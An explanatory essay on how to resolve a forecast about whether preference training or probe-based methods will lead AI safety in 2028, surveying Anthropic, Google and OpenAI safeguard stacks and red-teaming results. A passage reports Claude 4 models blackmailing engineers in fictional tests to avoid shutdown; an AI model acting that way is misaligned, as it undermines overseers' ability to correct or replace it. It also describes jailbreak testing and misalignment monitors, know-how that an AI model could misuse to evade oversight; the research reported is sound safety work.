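# Measuring which AI safety method leads in production: resolution metrics for forecasts

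## The forecast and what it takes to resolve it

AI developers use several methods to keep a language model from giving harmful answers. They train the model to decline and run separate programs that check its inputs and outputs. Some now also monitor or adjust the model's internal computations while it runs. A developer can use all of these on the same model, and people who follow the field disagree about which will matter most in a few years. One way to turn this disagreement into a forecast is to ask whether training on preferences will still be the leading safety method in deployed models in 2028, or whether methods that work on a model's internals will have overtaken it.

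Both answers have some support. Training on human feedback is one of the most common approaches to AI safety, according to the background text of *Is RLHF good for AI safety?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. On the other side, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has argued that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

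The forecast is hard to resolve because "leading" is ambiguous. Suppose a developer releases a model in 2028. Because of preference training, the model declines 900 of every 1,000 harmful requests, and a detector that reads its internals stops 80 of the remaining 100. The developer's safety documentation gives three pages to the training and twelve to the detector, and 17 of the 20 people who joined the safety team that year work on internals. Ruth and Tom must decide whether preference training still leads. Ruth answers YES because training stopped more requests, while Tom answers NO because the developer gives more pages and new staff to internals. They agree on every fact, so more evidence would not settle their disagreement.

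A forecast in this state can hardly be proved wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, observed that vague predictions are difficult to falsify, and that forecasters who seem to have been wrong can always say that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. Someone who had predicted a takeover by internals could say in 2029 that 17 hires out of 20 was nearly a takeover and that it will be complete in 2030.

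### The methods

Preference training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. People or another AI model judge which of several answers is better, and training adjusts the weights so that the model gives the preferred kind of answer more often. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to maximise a reward based on human judgments. This training happens before release. The released model has no separate component for refusals, because they come from the same weights as everything else it writes.

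An external classifier is a separate model that reads a conversation and scores it for harm. It runs while the model it guards is in use and doesn't change that model's weights. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to guard its Claude models. It assesses the user's prompt first, then reads the response in batches as the model writes it. It assesses the text in the context of the whole conversation, which helps it catch coded language that would look harmless on its own.

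A probe also works during use, but it reads activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes each piece of text. The linear probes that Cunningham and colleagues train are very simple classifiers. At its most basic, such a probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability of harm:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top a_t + b)$$

Here $a_t$ is the list of activations at position $t$ in the text, $w$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learned from labelled examples of harmful and harmless conversations, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The guarded model has to compute $a_t$ anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. This makes it attractive as a first screen, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several teams that put probes in front of a language-model classifier that takes more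 compute.

Activation steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. While the model runs, the developer adds a vector, such as one associated with honest answers, to the activations. This gives $a_t' = a_t + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The weights don't change, and the direct effect ends when the developer stops adding the vector. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interpretability is the best path to alignment* thinks steering has much the same effect as changing the prompt, and suspects it has the same weakness, which is that a model under pressure to be nice may only appear nice.

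The forecast compares preference training with methods that use a model's internals, including probes and steering. External classifiers, which read only text, belong to neither group. If they led in 2028, preference training would have lost its lead, but not to internals-based methods, so a yes-or-no question needs a rule for that case.

### How a question gets its answer

On a platform such as Metaculus, forecasters give probabilities for future events, and the platform scores them once the outcome is known. A common scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave preference training an 80% chance of still leading would score 0.04 if Ruth resolved the question as yes and 0.64 if Tom resolved it as no.

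Resolution criteria are the written rules for which outcome settles a question and which sources determine it. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract, because if two diligent readers interpret them differently, one will probably score poorly through no fault of their own. Ambiguity also makes the forecasts less informative, since nobody can tell which event each person was predicting. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus therefore tells writers to define their terms, name authoritative sources (ideally figures that a reliable body publishes regularly), and specify what should happen if a source becomes unavailable.

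On Metaculus, an administrator normally applies the resolution rule, and the platform rejects most questions that would take more than about 15 minutes to resolve. A question about safety methods will exceed that limit if the resolver has to read a dozen technical documents. For unusually important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a named person or group with the authority to decide. Manifold's question on RLHF instead uses a poll of the site's users, which shows only what they think.

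Sometimes no honest answer is available, so the resolver annuls the question, which closes as N/A, and nobody gets a score. Metaculus has two labels for this, "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question is not, and both have the same effect on scores. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a historical annulment rate of about 8% on Metaculus. The paper also describes a system in which AI agents write and resolve questions. An expert forecaster checked 100 of these questions by hand, and three needed annulment because data were missing. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources for the other two did not publish the required figures.

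Forecasts about AI developers are very vulnerable to missing data because the companies control the figures. Manifold's *End of pre-training era for language models*, a question closely related to the 2028 forecast, has already had this problem. It concerns whether, before 2026, a developer would spend more computation on fine-tuning a frontier language model than on pre-training it. Pre-training is the initial bulk learning, and fine-tuning here covers all reinforcement learning and other deliberate training that comes after. The deadline passed without a clear answer. In January 2026 the question's creator reopened it until the end of the year and offered to settle it sooner if someone produced the numbers for a 2025 run. The best candidate in the comments was Grok 4, based on what the commenter called "pretty weak evidence". If the answer is still unclear at the end of the year, the question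 resolves N/A.

### The clairvoyance test

Writers can catch many faults in advance with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who knows the future could answer it without asking what the writer meant. In decision analysis, where the test comes from, the clairvoyant knows every measurable quantity, past, present and future, but offers no judgment. Metaculus gives an AI example that struggles to pass, which is whether an AI will show a goal that its human creators did not supply. "Will preference training still lead in 2028?" fails for the same reason. Even with every refusal, invoice and payroll record from 2028, the clairvoyant would have to ask what preference training is supposed to lead in.

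A question has to pass the test, but passing is far from enough, because a resolver, unlike a clairvoyant, can't see a developer's private accounts. Manifold's question on fine-tuning nearly passes, but its resolution still stalled.

Metaculus recommends replacing a question that can't be resolved with a series of specific, testable propositions. For "Will the US decline as a world power?", one replacement could ask whether the country still tops the IMF's annual GDP rankings, which anyone can look up. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described a trade-off between rigor and relevance, because the questions that resolve cleanly tend to be about small things that each bear only a little on the big question people care about. He proposed building clusters of these small questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, likewise recommend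 a portfolio that mixes resolvable questions that may not be relevant with relevant ones that may not be resolvable.

Making a forecast easier to resolve can make it much less informative about which safety method leads. Manifold's *Will relaxed adversarial training be used in practice for LLM alignment* concerns a technique that perturbs a model's internal activations during training or auditing. Its creator considered asking whether the technique would become as ubiquitous as RLHF, but settled for a question that is easier to check: whether, before 2028, at least one AI lab worth over $1 billion is publicly known to use a version that works on large models and improves their safety. A resolver can answer that, but one lab's use of a technique is weak evidence about which method leads. A trader could accept the market's 79% probability and still expect preference training to dominate for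 another decade.

### How questions go wrong

*Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists the common ways such questions fail, and the 2028 forecast could fail in most of these ways.

The term "work on internals" is ambiguous because it can mean several things. *Large Language Models*, a page by Goodfire, which interprets other developers' models, describes using probes to find the training data behind a harmful behaviour. Filtering out those data and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%. The probe need not run in the finished product, where only the changed weights remain. Ruth would call this method training and Tom would call it internals, and neither would be wrong unless the forecast had a rule for such borderline methods.

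A question is underspecified when its criteria don't cover an outcome that could easily occur. The guide's example is a question on whether software transcribes speech better than people do, when a study might find that the software wins in some domains and loses in most others. The same problem can arise when comparing safety methods. Suppose probes stop most requests about biological weapons and preference training stops most other harmful requests. A rule that gives the lead to whichever method "stops more harmful requests" doesn't specify whether a request about bioweapons counts the same as a request for a rude poem.

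A resolution is spurious when it satisfies a question's wording but not its intent. If a developer's own statement can settle the question, one line in a launch announcement about interpretability being "the foundation of our safety work" would resolve it in favor of internals. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* has this weakness in its title, since a company can announce a solution that it does not have. A question can also resolve negatively even though the event happened. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the contract resolved negatively because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which would not give it. A question that depends on a developer confirming what runs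 inside its product could fail for the same reason.

A question has a trivial pathway if an unrelated event can resolve it before the event of interest can occur. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* resolves NO if the team dissolves or significantly reorganises first, so a forecaster could do well by studying OpenAI's internal politics and ignoring the research. Similarly, if a question about the 2028 forecast counted pages in developers' safety documents, a communications department's decision to publish shorter ones could determine the result.

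Review before publication removes some of these faults, but not all. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, another LessWrong post, reports that many Metaculus questions still resolve ambiguously after moderators have reviewed them. An alternative to tight wording is to let trusted experts decide. Tetlock described a measure of this kind, which he credited to Drazen Prelec of MIT. Alongside the small questions about Russia, forecasters would also predict whether an expert panel will judge that the country has become more aggressive. Gil also sees a place for a trusted arbiter where a precise rule would probably miss the point. But forecasters must then predict the arbiter's judgment, and arbiters in this field may disagree as Ruth and Tom do, in which case a panel of three who share Ruth's view and two who share Tom's would resolve the question YES.

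### Metrics and standards

The alternative is to tie "leads" to a number. Four candidates are the share of computing power that goes to each method, the share of harmful outputs that each one blocks, the prominence of each in system cards (the documents that developers publish with a model to describe its testing, risks and safeguards), and the number of staff who work on each. With any one of these, Ruth and Tom would agree on the answer if they could find the figures. Four standards determine whether that answer would be a good one.

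Validity is how closely the metric tracks the forecast's subject, which is how much the safety of deployed models depends on each method. Tom's count of new hires has low validity because a developer may well hire for problems it has not solved yet.

Observability is whether an outsider can get the number from public sources by the resolution date. Metrics that are easier to observe are often less valid. Absences are especially hard to confirm. Bosse and colleagues found that their AI resolvers struggled to verify that an event had not happened when it would not have been widely reported anyway. For example, a developer could steer a product's activations for a year without telling anyone, so finding no mention of steering would be weak evidence that the developer hadn't used it.

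A metric must also be stable under small engineering changes. Cunningham and colleagues at first screened all traffic with a small language-model classifier, which passed suspicious conversations to one that needed more computation. They later used a linear probe for the screening instead, largely to save computation. A metric that credits whichever detector fires first would record this change as internals suddenly becoming the leading method.

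Resistance to gaming matters because the people a metric describes can often change it. Gil recounts a secondhand story about a market on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. During a livestream, someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and promised more if he deleted tweets. He deleted many, and at least one person made $30,000. AI developers have more at stake in how their safety work looks, and they write their own system cards. A metric is reasonably safe from them when moving it would take about as much effort as changing the safety work itself.

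## How deployed systems combine training, classifiers and probes

All four metrics require separating one method's contribution from another's. This is difficult because the largest developers use several methods on the same model, and one request can pass through all of them. Together, these methods are the layers of a safety stack, including those that training builds into the model. Developers connect the layers in different ways, which determines what an outsider could count.

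### A request's path through Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic has described one of its stacks, Constitutional Classifiers++, in unusual detail. The final version that Cunningham and colleagues tested guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Suppose someone asks Claude a question about chemistry. As Claude writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, a linear probe repeatedly computes a score from Claude's activations. While the score stays below a threshold, the user gets whatever Claude writes, which may well be a refusal, because Claude's training shapes its answer whether or not the probe flags the exchange. If the score crosses the threshold, the system passes the exchange to an external classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model. In this arrangement, called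 a cascade, a detector that uses little compute screens every exchange, and one that uses more examines only the suspicious ones.

The classifier doesn't simply overrule the probe. The system combines their scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a logit, which is a probability $p$ rewritten as $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A logit of 0 means a 50% chance of harm, a positive logit means harm is more likely than not, and a negative logit means it is less likely than not. The weighted sum inside $\sigma$ in the probe formula is also a logit. Logits spread out probabilities that are close to certainty, so 90% becomes 2.2 and 99.9% becomes 6.9. A near-certain score from one detector can therefore outweigh a mild score in the opposite direction from another.

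Suppose the system blocks an exchange when the final logit is above 0, so that both detectors' scores affect the decision. The probe gives 2.0 (an 88% chance of harm) and the classifier gives −1.5 (18%). The final logit is 1.1 − 0.675 = 0.425, so the system blocks the answer, although the classifier alone would have allowed it. If the probe had given 1.0 instead, the final logit would have been −0.125 and the system would have allowed the answer, although the probe's score still meant that harm was more likely than not.

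Each detector's influence on the combined score depends on the size of its logits as well as its weight, so the probe's weight of 0.55 doesn't mean that it contributes 55% of the result. If the classifier's logits typically ranged from −10 to 10 and the probe's only from −2 to 2, the classifier would determine the outcome in most cases despite its smaller weight.

The probe also owes something to external classifiers. In experiments on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, Cunningham and colleagues trained it on scores from a classifier that they had fine-tuned from that same model. (Labels from their synthetic data pipeline worked about equally well.) These scores describe a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge an unfinished one. An exchange that ends with instructions for a weapon may begin with a harmless greeting, and a probe that training penalised for every low score in such an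 exchange would learn to be suspicious of greetings. The researchers therefore gave each position $t$ in the text its own weight in the training loss:

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's logit averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest scores. Positions already scored as harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can keep scoring the greeting as harmless. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which suits a system where one flag cuts off the rest of the answer. The averaging keeps a single odd token from triggering that flag.

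### Test results

Anthropic ran the finished system in shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without acting on it, on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, which it would have refused in live use. The original version of Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, refused 0.38%.

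These figures show how little the system would disturb users, but not how much harm it stops, since a detector that never fired would have a flag rate of zero. To measure protection, Anthropic paid red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Against the finished system, red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

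Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, of which the last is the probe cascade:

| System | Model it guarded | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
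| Two external classifiers in a cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last row has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the probe cascade had been exactly as weak as the single classifier in the second row, red-teamers would have found 1.75 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and would have found one or none almost half the time (assuming that attempts are independent). Even at the rate in the first row, the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%. The guarded models also differed, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties before it tested the third system. The result is strong evidence that Anthropic could put a probe in front without making the system obviously weaker, using a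 small fraction of the compute, but weak evidence that the probe made the system stronger.

### Why a probe and a classifier do better together

An experiment that Cunningham and colleagues ran on stored attacks gives better evidence of the probe's contribution. They took about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and counted the attacks each one missed. The probe on Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4%. It did better than a small external classifier and almost as well as a classifier based on Haiku 4.5, which is about three times as large as the small one.

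The researchers then combined the detectors in pairs. Adding the small classifier to the Haiku classifier helped a little. Adding the probe instead helped a lot, and that pair missed fewer attacks than any other combination. So how much a detector adds depends on the detector it is paired with as well as on its own accuracy.

The reason seems to be that the probe makes different mistakes. Suppose two detectors each miss 10 of 100 attacks. If their misses are unrelated, only about one attack will get past both, but if they miss the same 10, the second detector adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues checked for this by ranking attacks by each detector's score and comparing the rankings. The probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. They conclude that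 the probe picks up signals that the external classifiers miss.

This result has two caveats. The researchers chose each pair's weighting on the same attacks they used to measure success, which somewhat inflates the results for every combination, though equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair. The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so some of the additional requests it flags would be ordinary questions from chemists.

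### Probes that can block by themselves

In Anthropic's cascade, the probe can clear an exchange by itself, but it can't block one without the classifier's score. Google DeepMind studied a cascade in which the probe can do either alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests it on requests for help with cyberattacks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the guarded model. The cascade passes a request if the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold, and classifies it as an attack if the score is at or above an upper one. If the score falls between the two, a language model reads the request and decides.

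With well-chosen thresholds, the cascade sent fewer than 10% of requests to the language model and still missed fewer attacks than the language model did when it read every request. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second reader, overall error was lowest when the model read about 8% of requests and the probe decided the rest alone. The margins of error are wide, and the researchers warn against reading much into the ranking of methods with similar results.

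The overall error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because almost all requests are harmless. By this measure the probe that the researchers chose scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04%, so the two are comparable. But the similar totals conceal large differences between kinds of attack:

| Attacks missed | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
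|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New disguises written by an AI model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Whether probes block more attacks than classifiers depends on which kinds of attack are most common in a given month. The probe would stop more attacks than the language model if most attackers copied known jailbreaks, but fewer if most built up to their request over a long conversation.

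The design of the probe matters just as much. A simple linear probe that averages its score over the entire prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average. The chosen probe, which averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, catches 97% of them. A metric that groups all probes together would hide this difference.

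Google says these findings informed the probes it now runs in public versions of Gemini, but the published error rates come from test sets. The researchers also list several limits. They studied only cyber misuse and only the user's input, so they don't know how well a probe could stop an answer halfway through. They didn't try probes that read every layer of the model, as Anthropic's does. Their methods also don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The researchers call training the first line of defence against misuse, but say current techniques aren't robust enough to prevent all of it, so they add monitors.

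### The same weights with different safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched two products with the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 is for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 is for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in a programme called Project Glasswing. Any effect preference training had on the weights is common to both products, which differ in the safeguards around the model.

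Fable 5 runs with classifiers that detect three kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means harvesting a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier fires, Fable 5 doesn't answer. In Anthropic's own apps, the request falls back to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user is told about the switch. Opus 4.8 may still refuse, because it has its own safety training, but the user often gets a useful answer from a model that could do less damage.

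Fallbacks can vary within one product. Anthropic later replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as Fable 5's fallback for biology. For developers who build on the model directly, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes classifiers that can decline a request and options for retrying it on another Claude model. OpenAI leaves more of this to the user, who can easily retry a GPT-5.6 Sol request stopped by safeguards on a less capable model in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The same flagged question could therefore count as a refusal or as an answered question, depending on where it was asked.

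Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of Fable 5's sessions. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% from the shadow deployment, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable 5's classifiers cover a much wider range of requests. Anthropic deliberately made them broad, so at first they caught most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones.

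Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so comparing them comes close to a controlled experiment on what the classifiers add. On a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, while Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, has what Anthropic calls the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in that test. In a separate bug bounty, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to do so and found no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

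Mythos 5 relies on restricted access as well as preference training. Anthropic decides who may use it, which prevents some of the misuse that classifiers prevent among public users. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards in place. The same weights would then support three safety stacks, so a resolver would have to establish which users were meant before deciding which method the model depends on.

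Outsiders also cannot always tell which detectors are in the stack. Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as separate AI systems that extend its earlier work. That could describe either a stack of external classifiers or a cascade with a probe in front, like the one on Sonnet 4.5. The difference is crucial for the forecast because only the cascade would be a method that uses internals.

Measurement also depends on the product being available. The US government applied export controls to both models on June 12, three days after the launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. A forecast question that relied on a sample of Fable 5's traffic from June 20 would have had no traffic to measure.

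### Layers that can stand in for each other

OpenAI names more of the safety layers in GPT-5.6 than Anthropic does for Fable 5, but gives less detail than Cunningham and colleagues do for their system. The preview system card describes four layers. First, OpenAI trains the models to be safe. Second, two of the models, Sol and Terra, run with new "activation classifiers", which, like probes, monitor the model's internals. They cover sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. Third, other systems scan certain conversations and block unsafe outputs in real time. Fourth, further systems check for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal. OpenAI calls the result "more than the sum of its parts". If that is right, giving each layer a percentage of the credit, with the total adding up to 100, would not describe the system well.

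After adding activation classifiers, OpenAI made its next big investment in training, even though the addition seems to support those who expect methods based on model internals to take over. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1 ahead of the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the new model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Out of 100 such requests, the trained refusals would leave 8 or 9 for the other layers instead of 41. Even if the activation classifiers worked exactly as well as before, they would have about a fifth as many attacks to stop, and their share of all blocked requests would fall.

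This figure comes from OpenAI's own test set, and real attackers may use other methods. OpenAI also credits the gain to "new training techniques" without saying whether they involve judgments about which answers are better, so it isn't clear that preference training in the strict sense produced it. Still, the change shows that the lead could move back towards training after a developer has adopted probes.

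An outside test of the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows how quickly the balance between safeguards can shift. SecureBio, which assesses the biological risks of AI models, got access on October 26, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. One benchmark consists of requests for help with evading screening. An early version without the system-level biology classifiers rarely refused these requests, whereas earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had shown refusals in the same setup. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request with those classifiers still off.

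Versions with the full production safeguards refused the task throughout, so an ordinary user would have noticed no change. Before the update, the system-level classifiers must have stopped most of these requests, since the model itself rarely did. Afterwards, the model's own refusals were enough. A metric based on what users experience would have missed this shift, and one based on which layer was necessary would have given different results a few weeks apart for what would soon be a single product.

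OpenAI also saw problems with the trained layer. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which was released with the model on November 17. One finding is that OpenAI adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. The trained layer can therefore become less resistant to jailbreaks from one release to the next, and a developer may repair it just before launch.

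All these layers guard against people who misuse a model. OpenAI has others for cases where the model itself takes unauthorised actions. For Astra, classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then review the action, while elsewhere, such as in the developer interface, the task stops. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for models used inside the company. Activation probes form "layer 0", followed by a model that reviews the case, an AI agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and finally human responders.

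Probes are a prominent part of that chain, but the chain monitors internal use, and the forecast is about deployed models. A resolver who read only the headings could easily count it anyway. OpenAI says the monitors on the public version of Astra can't replace good alignment, and that it wants future models to behave well enough never to set them off. If it succeeds, the monitors will block nothing, and a metric based on blocked actions will score them at zero, however much OpenAI relies on them in case the training fails.

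## Deciding what counts as each method and what counts as leading

Ruth and Tom have to make two decisions before they count anything, and either one can reverse the answer. They need a rule that assigns each safety layer to a method, because many layers borrow from several. They also have to agree on how large an advantage must be, and how long it must last, to count as a lead.

### Hard cases

Training on AI feedback is the easiest mixed case to classify. An AI model compares answers using a constitution, a document that describes how the developer wants its AI to behave, and the developer trains on those comparisons. This counts as preference training, which includes training on judgments by AI, unless the rule classifies the method by the document behind the judgments.

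A developer can also train a model to reason over a written safety policy before it answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reasoning allows OpenAI's models to follow specific guidelines and policies the company has set. The training changes the weights before release, but the standard comes from the written policy, and the reasoning happens while the model is in use.

Probes that supply the reward for training are harder to place. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used such probes to train Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, to state fewer falsehoods. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web and label claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict those labels. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma keeps, retracts or corrects it, and other probes score the retractions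 and corrections. During reinforcement learning, those scores are part of the reward. The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, which presumably makes it harder for the model in training to learn activations that fool them.

The same probes also run after training, flagging doubtful claims as Gemma writes and picking the best of 32 attempts at a correction. The whole system made Gemma 58% less likely to hallucinate. Ten of those 58 points came from the retrained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from placing corrections in the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made the rest more accurate, and 13 came from corrections that fixed the flagged claims. So 48 points depended on probes running during use. Training also contributed to those 48 points, since the same monitoring reduced hallucinations by only about 31% when used with the original Gemma.

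Anthropic's cascade contains two more hard cases. The first is its external classifier, which started as Claude Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic used the released version, the classifier's weights carry the effects of that model's preference training. The second is the Sonnet 4 probe, because the external classifier whose scores it learned from had been trained on synthetic conversations that Cunningham and colleagues based on a constitution about weapons.

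### Three classification rules

One workable rule is to classify a method first by what it changes in the model. A method that changes weights is training, and one that changes activations is internals-based. If a method changes neither, the rule classifies it by what it reads, so a detector that reads activations is internals-based and one that reads text is an external classifier. The order matters for a probe used as a reward, which reads activations but counts as training because it changes weights.

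Another rule sorts methods by whose judgment their signal ultimately reflects. A third sorts them by whether they run before release or during use.

| Case | By what it changes, then what it reads | By where its signal comes from | By when it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback guided by a constitution | Training | AI preferences, or the constitution | Before release |
| Training to reason over a written policy | Training | The policy | Before release |
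| Probe score as a reward | Training | Internals, or the model that labelled the probe's data | Before release |
| The same probes checking answers | Internals | Internals, or the model that labelled the probe's data | During use |
| Classifier fine-tuned from a preference-trained model | External classifier | The constitution behind its training data | During use |
| Probe trained on a classifier's labels | Internals | The classifier, or the constitution behind it | During use |

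The signal rule reclassifies the most cases but also leaves the most unsettled. Most signals have a chain of sources, and the rule gives no reason to choose one source over another. Ruth could trace the Sonnet 4 probe back to a text classifier and then to a document, and conclude that Anthropic's best-known internals-based method isn't based on internals at all. Outsiders would also struggle to apply the rule, because developers rarely publish where their rewards come from.

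Timing is much easier to observe. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) already has separate headings for model training and for safeguards at inference time, when the model is in use. But the timing rule puts probes and external classifiers in one group. If inference-time methods overtook training in 2028, Tom still wouldn't know whether methods that use the model's internals had taken the lead.

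The rule based on what a method changes or reads is the best of the three if the resolver applies it to each component separately. Goodfire's system then counts once as training and once as an internals-based method. But the rule hides what internals contribute to training. Probe rewards are one example, and Cunningham and colleagues mention other work that fine-tunes models with training objectives based on their internals. If developers used such methods for most of their safety training in 2028 and ran no probes in the product, the rule would give internals-based methods no credit. Tom could fairly object that internals had made the model safe. A companion question about the source of training signals would address his objection, but it would probably be hard to resolve.

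### From preferences to documents and examples

A forecast that defines training clearly still needs to define preference training. The term fitted Anthropic's Claude 4 models of 2025 well. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that most of the data used to make those models helpful, honest and harmless was standard RLHF data from chats, with no examples of tool use. In fictional tests where Claude 4 acted as an agent, it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, which the researchers largely blame on gaps in the safety training.

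Anthropic has since changed its methods. It trains Claude on synthetic documents about its constitution, including fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and then on high-quality example answers. It also uses reinforcement learning in varied environments. Training on the documents would not ordinarily count as preference training, because it doesn't involve comparing answers, but it can still have a large effect. In one experiment, a large set of documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

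In another experiment, the researchers generated scenarios that tempted an AI to act unethically, used a judge model to keep only transcripts in which it resisted, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate about 10,000 of them. These example answers are a borderline case because an AI selected them, but Claude was trained only to copy them. Misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse. Training on answers that included explicit ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3%.

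Anthropic may still use preferences despite these results. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods can't replace good reinforcement learning, which may still get some of its rewards from preference judgments. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes post-training, the training that follows pre-training, as aimed at the values in Claude's constitution. It mentions "preference selection" in a passage about crowd workers. A resolver could conclude that people still compare answers for Anthropic, but couldn't tell how much their comparisons matter.

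OpenAI's description is just as broad. Its alignment work on GPT-6 Astra "spans the entire training stack", from the mix of pre-training data to grading during reinforcement learning. Training includes many examples of how to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Grading can be a form of preference training, since scoring one answer above another in effect expresses a preference, but choosing pre-training data is not preference training.

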